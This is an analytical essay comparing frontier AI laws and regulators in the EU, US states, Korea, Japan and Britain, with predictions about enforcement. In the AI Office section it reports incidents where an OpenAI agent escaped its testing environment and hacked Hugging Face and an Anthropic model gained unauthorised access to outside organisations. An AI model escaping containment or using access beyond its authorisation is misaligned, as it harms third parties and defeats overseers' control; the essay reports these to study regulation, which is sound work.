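The EU's AI Act goes further than process rules. Its objective clause ranks neither protection nor innovation first, and the recitals don't settle the order. Recital 1 begins with the internal market and the uptake of AI, "while ensuring a high level of protection", and ends with support for innovation. Recital 2 puts protection first, "while boosting innovation and employment". Recital 3 adds that differing national laws could hamper innovation, so a company can cite the Act's protective duties as a benefit to business.

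The Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to models "with systemic risk". The definition covers "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on matters such as public health, safety and fundamental rights, when the effects can spread at scale. Because the harm need not have occurred, this is a precautionary standard, although the Act doesn't name the precautionary principle. It is incompatible with ITIF's demand for concrete evidence of harm.

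Under Article 51 in the European Commission's current text of the Act, a model falls into this class if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations (ten trillion trillion). The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. The 2026 amendments left these criteria unchanged.

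The developer (the "provider" in the EU AI Act) must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. Companies plan large training runs in advance, so this may be before training ends. According to *Recital 112*, the provider can then try to show that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk. The provider therefore bears the burden of proof at this step, and the Commission does not have to find anything wrong with the model first.

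The EU AI Act's *Article 55* lists what the provider must do:

- test the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level
- report serious incidents to the AI Office
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks

The duty to mitigate is more than a process rule, since a company can break it even if its paperwork is in order.

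Under *Recital 114*, companies should test a model, particularly before first putting it on the market, and keep assessing it afterwards. *Recital 111* gives one reason to continue: people may understand a model's full capabilities better once it is in use. This is close to Gans's point that regulators can learn some things only from use, though the Act does not require companies to release models in stages.

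### What the Code of Practice adds

Article 55 is short, so companies needed to know what counts as adequate compliance. The Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice on 10 July 2025 and guidelines on who must comply on 18 July, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*. Companies can follow the Code, which independent experts drafted, to demonstrate compliance until a European standard is available. A company that follows neither the Code nor a standard must convince the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

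The Code's Safety and Security chapter is for models with systemic risk. In its recital on precaution, signatories recognise that the precautionary principle is important for systemic risks that scientists cannot yet fully assess because data are lacking or poor. Signatories should therefore consider where AI research and adoption are heading when they identify risks. Under the proportionality recital, the amount of scrutiny and documentation should match the risk.

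The chapter also has a recital on innovation, but it is about better methods of making AI safe. It doesn't call for weighing how much a safeguard would hinder the development of new products, as the innovation principle would.

A signatory must always examine four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of control over the model, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. The company defines in advance how much risk it considers acceptable, tests the model against that limit and commits not to go ahead if the risk exceeds it. It normally sends the AI Office a report on the model by the time of release. The Commission can therefore see the company's reasoning, but the company makes the first decision about acceptable risk, which the Commission's guidelines of 2000 described as an "eminently political" decision.

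Proportionality also limits the regulator. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* points out that the regulator must obtain useful information about risks without overburdening the provider. The European Commission tries to exempt smaller developers altogether. Its *General FAQ* says its guidelines let the vast majority of developers build on existing models "without excessive regulatory burden". The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority.

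### Whether the Commission can stop a release

Companies do not need the European Commission's permission to release a model, but since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules. Under Article 93, it may request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is "necessary and appropriate". A provider that ignores the request risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

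The Commission can demand safeguards against a systemic risk only if its own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The clause on withdrawal has no such condition, although withdrawal is the harsher measure. If a provider challenged a withdrawal in court, the judges would probably limit the power by applying proportionality and asking whether safeguards would have been enough.

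The power may also come too late. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research or development before release, so the Commission probably could not order a company to keep such a model in the laboratory. Recital 112 acknowledges that the rules may be harder to enforce after an open-source release. A recall is useful when the company runs the model on its own servers, but it does little about copies people have already downloaded, and the argument for precaution is strongest for those copies.

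### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Its legislative findings first cover the state's lead in AI and the technology's benefits, then catastrophic risk. Its binding duties concern only catastrophic risk. They apply to developers that have used more than 10^26 operations to train a model, ten times the EU's threshold. Most of the duties apply only to those developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

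A large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. By the time it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report that summarises its risk assessments and describes any role outside evaluators played. It must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects whistleblowers.

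A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident must have certain causes, such as a model helping with weapons of mass destruction or evading its developer's control. As in the EU, the harm need not have happened. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation but has no power under the law to stop a release.

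SB 53 also provides for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for AI research. A separate consortium is to plan it, so the officials who receive incident reports don't have to promote the technology as well.

New York made a similar change within a single bill. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, prohibited large developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments with lawmakers, who enacted them in 2026. The amended act drops the prohibition and follows California in its thresholds and published frameworks. It sets a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

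Both states therefore considered a substantive rule but settled on process rules, which Casper and colleagues had recommended when evidence is limited. If a developer's published report revealed an obvious and serious danger, neither law would allow an official to block the release for that reason. The state would have to use other powers or ask the company to wait.

### South Korea and Japan

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, states both aims in its first article, which is meant to protect people's rights and dignity, and to improve the quality of life and strengthen national competitiveness. Protection comes first, but much of the act promotes AI, including by supporting research, training data and data centres.

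The safety duties for the largest models apply to those trained with at least 10^26 operations that also meet further criteria. The operator must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, have a system for dealing with safety incidents, and submit the results to the science ministry. Other duties apply to "high-impact" uses, such as health care and hiring, and to generative AI, which companies must label. The minister can order a company to stop or correct a violation, which could interrupt a release. The maximum fine for ignoring the order is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), a trivial sum for a frontier developer. The ministry also announced a grace period of at least a year for fines.

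In February 2025, Casper and colleagues compared how many of their 15 measures different jurisdictions had adopted. By their count, the EU had adopted nine in full and five in part, and South Korea had adopted three in full and five in part. The Korean act had no incident reporting rules that met their standard, and no rules on whistleblowers.

Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 is the clearest example of a law that puts innovation first. Its purpose is to promote AI research and the use of AI to benefit daily life and the economy. One of its principles calls for transparency because improper use can lead to crime, leaks of personal data and copyright infringement. But no level of computation or capability triggers a duty. Companies are expected to cooperate with government policy, but the act contains no penalties. The government studies cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and gives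 guidance. Ministries can still use existing laws, such as those on privacy or product safety, against particular harms.

| Law | Which aim comes first | What triggers a duty | Who produces evidence | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Neither | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10^25 operations, or designation | The provider; the Commission can also test the model | Restriction, withdrawal or recall |
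| SB 53 | Benefits in the findings, safety in the duties | More than 10^26 operations; most duties also require revenue above $500 million | The developer | None |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Safety | Much the same as SB 53 | The developer | None |
| Korean AI Basic Act | Rights and dignity, followed by competitiveness | 10^26 operations and further criteria; certain uses | The operator | Order to stop or correct a violation |
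| Japanese AI Promotion Act | Innovation | Nothing specific | The government, with companies' cooperation | None |

### Counting computation

The four laws with binding duties all use training computation to identify the most capable models. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that this approach could fail. The thresholds are based on the assumption that companies make models more capable mainly by using more data and computing power in pretraining, the first stage of training. Developers had begun to gain more from "reasoning" methods, in which a model does extra computation while answering. Caputo expected that, if this continued, more companies would reach the frontier without regulators noticing.

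Bengio and colleagues have since confirmed part of this, reporting that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after initial training. The laws partly account for these techniques. The EU counts computation for synthetic data and fine-tuning, and California also counts later training. Neither threshold includes the computation a model uses when it answers. A developer that used 5 × 10^25 operations would have duties in the EU but none under the Californian or Korean rules for the largest models, even if its model outperformed all others.

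The EU can address this because the Commission can designate a model below the threshold based on its capabilities, autonomy, access to tools and number of users. It can also change the threshold without a new act of Parliament and the Council. In California, officials can only recommend new definitions to the legislature.

Casper and colleagues defend the use of such thresholds for process rules like registration, where a harmless company that is wrongly included only has to do some paperwork. This defense is weaker for Article 55, which also requires companies above the threshold to mitigate risks and secure their models. This is a reason to let companies rebut the presumption, as the EU does, and to start the more burdensome duties only where tests indicate danger.

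### Who decides whether the safeguards are good enough

All four binding laws make developers produce most of the evidence, which is sensible because they know their models best, but they also have the most to gain from a release. To address both points, *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that lawmakers begin with broad safety principles, because the risks are poorly understood and detailed rules would soon be out of date. Developers would work out how to meet the principles, while regulators and outside experts supervised them closely. More detailed rules would follow as the authorities learned more.

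The recommendation assumes that regulators are better at judging a company's safety practices than at designing them, and that lawmakers quickly give regulators the staff to evaluate those practices. Without close supervision, a broad principle leaves the developer to decide what safety means.

The EU comes close to this model by combining a short Article 55, a detailed Code and an office that can reject a company's methods. California's law gives much less room for outside judgment. The attorney general can penalise a large developer that omits a required topic from its framework or breaks its own promises, but the law sets no minimum level of safety that the framework must achieve. A company that promises strict limits therefore takes on more legal risk than one that promises vague ones, which gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague.

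## The bodies that oversee frontier AI and how they are likely to behave

How strict a broad safety duty is in practice depends on the officials who judge whether a company has met it. In the EU, the United States and Britain, the officials who test frontier models work in departments that also promote the AI industry. The record of older agencies suggests looking at the order of each body's aims, who controls its staff and money, what deadlines it faces, whether it can refuse a product and who can overrule it.

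### The EU AI Office

The European Commission created the AI Office by a decision of 24 January 2024, a few months before the AI Act became law. Novelli, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *A Robust Governance for the AI Act*, compare three ways of organising such a body. The EU could keep the work in a Commission department, give it to an agency at arm's length, or have a department and one or more agencies share it. They prefer the shared design, but the Commission kept the work in its own digital department. They point out that EU agencies usually stay close to the department they work with, so a separate AI agency might have been less independent than its separate status suggests.

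According to the European Commission's web page *European AI Office*, the office supports the development and adoption of trustworthy AI "while protecting people against risks". It has more than 125 staff in six units. The AI Safety unit and the Regulation and Compliance unit deal mainly with the rules. The other four work on research, innovation policy and uses of AI in areas such as health. The page lists the 2026 amendments to the AI Act, which postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, among the initiatives that promote AI.

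The office's scientific leadership also serves both aims. Its new lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford, will support work on "innovation and adoption" as well as model testing, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). This is efficient if the two tasks draw on the same knowledge, but if they compete for Abate's time, the multitask model predicts that the more visible one will get priority.

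*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The EU budget pays for the office, and developers pay no supervisory fee, unlike the largest online platforms under the Digital Services Act. Funding for a bigger team therefore has to compete with the Commission's other spending.

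The office prepares decisions, but the Commission legally takes them, so commissioners can overrule the office's experts. The EU courts can review these decisions and can change the amount of a fine themselves.

### What the AI Office has done with its powers

For a year before August 2026, the most advanced developers had duties that the European Commission could not enforce. Its AI Office held what it calls technical compliance dialogues instead. The Commission still describes these as "a first tool of choice" and says it may use formal powers where dialogue is not enough.

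The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about how they assess and reduce those risks. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that supervision had been very cooperative before the requests. Mätzler's firm represents developers, so this is a view from the companies' side.

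By then two incidents had given the office a concrete reason to ask. In July an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. In the other, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating both companies.

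*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) adds that both had already handed over documents voluntarily, which the office found insufficient. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. Lawyers dispute whether the Act applies at all, because it exempts research and testing before release. The Commission may therefore have the least power over the stage at which these accidents happened.

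In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists that it was "high time" for the developers to "get their house in order" and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents. The Commission does not appear to have gone beyond requests so far, and four months is too short to tell whether it will.

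### The American center

The United States has no frontier AI regulator, but it does have a testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Biden administration created CAISI in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's standards agency. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave it its present name and role in June 2025. He said it would support American innovation and test models for threats to national security, and told it to oppose burdensome foreign rules on American technology.

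CAISI has no statute of its own. A secretary created it, and a secretary can reorganise it, just as Interior secretaries created, split and reunited their department's offshore drilling agency. CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements and can't order a developer to do anything. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that an executive order in June 2026 had set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models.

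The reviews may not be very voluntary in practice. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. If so, companies already wait for an answer from officials who have no legal test to apply, no published deadline and no duty to give reasons, which would leave a court little to review.

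| | EU AI Office | American center | British AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Commission decision, then powers under the AI Act | Commerce Secretary's decision | Ministers' decision |
| Aims | Protection and promotion, unranked | Security testing and support for American innovation | Research on serious risks, inside a department that promotes AI |
| Money | EU budget | Federal budget | Department's budget |
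| Deadline | None in the Act for finishing an evaluation | Mostly the developer's launch date | Mostly the developer's launch date |
| Power over a model | Commission can seek restriction, withdrawal or recall after release | None of its own | None |
| Who can overrule it | Commissioners and EU courts | Commerce Secretary and president | Ministers |

### Three bills for a regulator in the Commerce Department

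By early December 2026, Congress had three serious frontier AI bills before it. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models.

| Bill | Who tests the models | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised), Rep. Lori Trahan | Independent verification organisations | Block dangerous models, but without binding federal safety standards |
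| MONITOR Act, Sen. Adam Schiff | Independent verification organisations | Refuse the approval that every advanced model would need before release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft), Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside the companies | Set safety standards, block release and limit how fast capabilities grow |

The FRONTIER Act began as a joint project of Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican. Their July version, which *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* describes as "a visibility bill at heart", required transparency reports, incident reports and independent audits, and gave the government an emergency power. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, Obernolte's office emphasised that the bill would spare smaller innovators federal red tape. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the revised bill.

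The MONITOR Act, which Schiff introduced on 3 December, would be the closest to drug approval. The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor, Maloy. It would let CAISI require developers to keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and to maintain a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let officials ban fully automated AI research. The government's power to stop a model in an emergency would take effect almost at once, but most of the other measures would start 18 months after the bill became law.

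All three bills leave the regulator in the Commerce Department, whose main job is to help American business. The SAFE AI Act also gives the power to block a release to the Commerce Secretary, whom the president can fire at will and who may be promoting exports of the same company's products. An independent commission like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission would be slightly better protected from the president, though President Trump dismissed one of its members in 2025. Congress could keep the expertise in the Commerce Department and still let another body challenge a decision to release, as wildlife officials can with federal building projects.

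The bills differ in how much the government would learn for itself. Government evaluators inside a company could watch a model during training and would not depend on the company's reports. But evaluators who work there for years may come to share the company's view of the risks, a danger legal scholars also see in regulatory sandboxes. Outside verifiers are less likely to adopt that view, but they are more exposed to commercial pressure if the developer chooses and pays them. The Federal Aviation Administration had a similar problem with the Boeing employees who certified aircraft on its behalf.

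### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute grew out of a task force that the government set up in 2023 with £100 million. It publishes research, advises ministers and tests models that developers choose to share, sometimes before release. It belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which also runs the government's plan to spread AI through the economy.

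Ministers can change the institute's aims without asking Parliament. In February 2025 they renamed it, replacing "Safety" with "Security", and said it would concentrate on threats such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons and would not work on bias or free speech. At the same time, they announced an agreement with Anthropic, whose models the institute tests, to explore using the company's AI in public services.

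The institute does not license models, so it cannot approve them too easily. Its weakness is that it relies on developers for access. A developer that dislikes its findings can share the next model later, or not at all, and the institute has no legal power to prevent this.

The UK government promised in July 2024 to legislate for the developers of the most powerful models. That November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the law would make their voluntary commitments binding and turn the AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) into an arm's-length body. Ministers had still not introduced a bill by late 2026. If they give the institute independence but no powers, it will resemble the European Food Safety Authority, whose opinions others can reject if they give reasons. If they make it a regulator, developers may become more guarded with its staff, with whom they now talk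 freely.

### Where AI differs from the older industries

Only a handful of companies train the most capable models. The FAA similarly has one dominant American maker of large airliners to supervise. Such a company can influence the law directly. In October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might have made it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous release. But with so few companies, a government can afford to put a permanent team in each one, which nobody could do for the makers of 21,000 registered chemicals.

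A bigger difference is how fast AI changes. If a model needs approval before release, slow officials can keep it off the market, as happened with genetically modified crops. If it can be released without approval, they may report on a model that its maker has already replaced.

Rivalry between states is an old pressure on regulators too, as the early nuclear programme showed, but it affects AI regulators differently in different places. The US Commerce Department supervises companies that the government regards as national assets, and under a House draft from June, CAISI would also assess competitors' systems, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Most of the companies the EU's AI Office supervises are American, so the Commission has less incentive to protect their success, but a recall could start a trade dispute with Washington and cut European businesses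 off from tools they use.

Finally, officials are unusually dependent on developers' own tests. A regulator could check a pesticide study by commissioning a second laboratory, but the best evidence about a frontier model is often about how it behaved during training, before any outsider had seen the model.

### Six predictions

The predictions below about how these bodies will behave are inferred from older agencies and a few months of enforcement. Each could be wrong, and an outsider should be able to check whether it is.

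#### 1. Staff and deadlines will shape conduct more than stated aims

The AI Office has a small evaluation team and no deadline for finishing its work, so it will probably rely on dialogue and written requests and run few full evaluations of its own. A licensing office under the MONITOR Act would instead face pressure to decide quickly. Developers would lose sales during every week of review, so Congress or the White House would soon press for a deadline, and approvals would begin to cluster just before it. Figures on drugs approved near a deadline suggest this pattern, though they are disputed. As REACH shows, a law's stated aims may reveal little about how strict it is.

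The best evidence against this is that Britain's Financial Conduct Authority loosened its rules after it received a growth objective, although pressure from ministers may explain the change.

The prediction fails if lawmakers change the AI Office's aims but not its staff or timetable, and the number of evaluations it does or formal orders it issues then changes sharply. It also fails if the evaluation team doubles in size but does no more evaluations than before.

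#### 2. Lawmakers will weaken precaution mainly through dates and thresholds

A politician can postpone a duty without claiming that any product is safe, whereas an official who clears a particular model has to sign that claim and may have to defend it later. The postponed duties in the AI Act and the abandoned revision of REACH both fit this pattern. The SAFE AI Act would also give companies a chance to seek delays, because most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law. If that happened in January 2027, companies would have until the summer of 2028 to ask for more time.

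Recent changes to frontier AI rules have not all loosened them. The EU amendments did not change the frontier threshold, and Lawfare notes that the delay to the high-risk duties did not directly affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models. American drafters made one threshold stricter. The June draft covered developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The July FRONTIER Act counted a developer as large if it had $50 million in revenue and had spent $1 billion on AI development over three years, which would cover a laboratory that spends heavily before it earns much.

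Lawmakers may well tighten some thresholds, but the prediction is that when protection does weaken, it will mostly be through later start dates and looser thresholds. The prediction is wrong if, by 2030, most of the weakening has come from decisions to accept poor safeguards in named models, while start dates and thresholds have held. Outsiders can check this only if the Commission publishes such decisions, since a choice to do nothing otherwise leaves no public record.

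#### 3. Courts will defer on the science and punish poor reasoning

A developer that asks EU judges to find its model safe will probably lose, but it has a fair chance if it shows, as the makers of titanium dioxide and fipronil did, that officials ignored relevant evidence or skipped a required step. Novelli and colleagues expect the first disputes to concern models that the Commission classes as risky even though their training fell below the computing threshold. They compare these disputes with Amazon's and Zalando's challenges to their classification under the Digital Services Act, which the General Court rejected in 2025. They also note that a case can delay the stricter duties, so wealthy developers may sue anyway.

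The Commission is most vulnerable to legal challenge where it has the fewest staff. It must base an order for safeguards on its own evaluation, and judges have previously annulled the kind of rushed work that a small team might produce.

American courts might accept the Commerce Department's estimate of an AI risk but decide for themselves what counts as "catastrophic". In *Baltimore Gas* (1983), a case about nuclear waste, the Supreme Court said judges should be most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. In *Loper Bright* (2024), it ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear statute.

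There may be few judgments to check this prediction against, because a company can settle, as TikTok did. Judges' wider power over fines also complicates the check. But the prediction would be wrong if a court struck down a thorough, well-reasoned restriction because the judges interpreted the test results differently, or upheld one that rested on no real assessment.

#### 4. Promotion will tend to win until something goes wrong

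In early June 2026, a bipartisan House draft would have overridden state AI laws for three years. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that by mid-September, after the summer's incidents, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own AI bill. *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) cited rogue agents as a reason to act. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups cited the same events when they asked the Senate for binding government standards. None of the three December bills would override stronger state laws.

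The EU followed a similar course with sexual images. The Commission opened an investigation into X in January 2026 after manipulated sexual images made with its Grok tool appeared on the platform, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Lawmakers then banned systems for making such images in the same amendments that gave other AI companies more time to comply.

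The change in Washington had causes other than the incidents. House drafters had already narrowed the override of state laws in their 22 July text, around the time the Hugging Face attack became known. According to the office of Rep. George Whitesides, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, asked the government that month to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. The Democrats' victory in the November elections also changed what Congress was likely to accept.

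A more serious objection to this prediction is that lawmakers can act before harm occurs, as they did with the AI Act and California's SB 53, although those laws mostly require companies to test and report. The prediction is wrong if Congress enacts binding safety standards after a year without a widely reported incident, or if the Commission restricts a model before anyone has reported harm from it. The older cases also suggest that the effect of an incident fades, since the FAA has already let Boeing resume some certification work.

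#### 5. Ranking safety first will help, but only a little

An AI regulator whose statute puts safety first should resist pressure longer than one with two equal aims, because its staff can cite the ranking when managers overrule them, and a court can enforce it. The AI Act doesn't rank its aims, so the AI Office's staff have no ranking to cite. This prediction is the least certain of the six, and the main evidence for it is the record of older agencies with unranked aims, such as the Atomic Energy Commission.

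Ranking an agency's aims in law did not prevent the Macondo blowout or the 737 MAX crashes, however. Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could apply a safety-first rule while also promoting trade.

The best test would be to compare how often managers in each body overrule their technical staff, and in which direction. If managers at a safety-first American regulator overruled staff in the developer's favour as often as those at the AI Office, ranking safety first would have achieved nothing. Neither the United States nor the EU routinely publishes these disagreements, but a law could require it at little cost.

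#### 6. Regulators will hear about most serious failures from someone else

The AI Office will probably learn of dangerous behaviour from developers, victims, whistleblowers or researchers before its own tests detect it. In the summer's incidents, officials asked for documents after the models had broken into other organisations' systems. The FAA and the NRC also relied on companies to find and report their own faults. A regulator that learns of a problem only after harm has occurred is practising ordinary prevention rather than precaution, whatever principle its law is based on.

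The AI Office has set up secure channels for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other firms' models. These should bring it information sooner, but it will still depend on others to provide it. Placing government evaluators inside the companies would be a bigger change, and if Congress adopts this, the prediction may fail in the United States but hold in the EU. Britain's institute could also prove the prediction wrong because its main job is testing models, although it would have to persuade the developer to act.

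The prediction would be much weaker if there were one clear case of a public body restricting or delaying a model because of a danger it found itself, before the developer or anyone else had reported it. Several such cases within a few years would refute the prediction.
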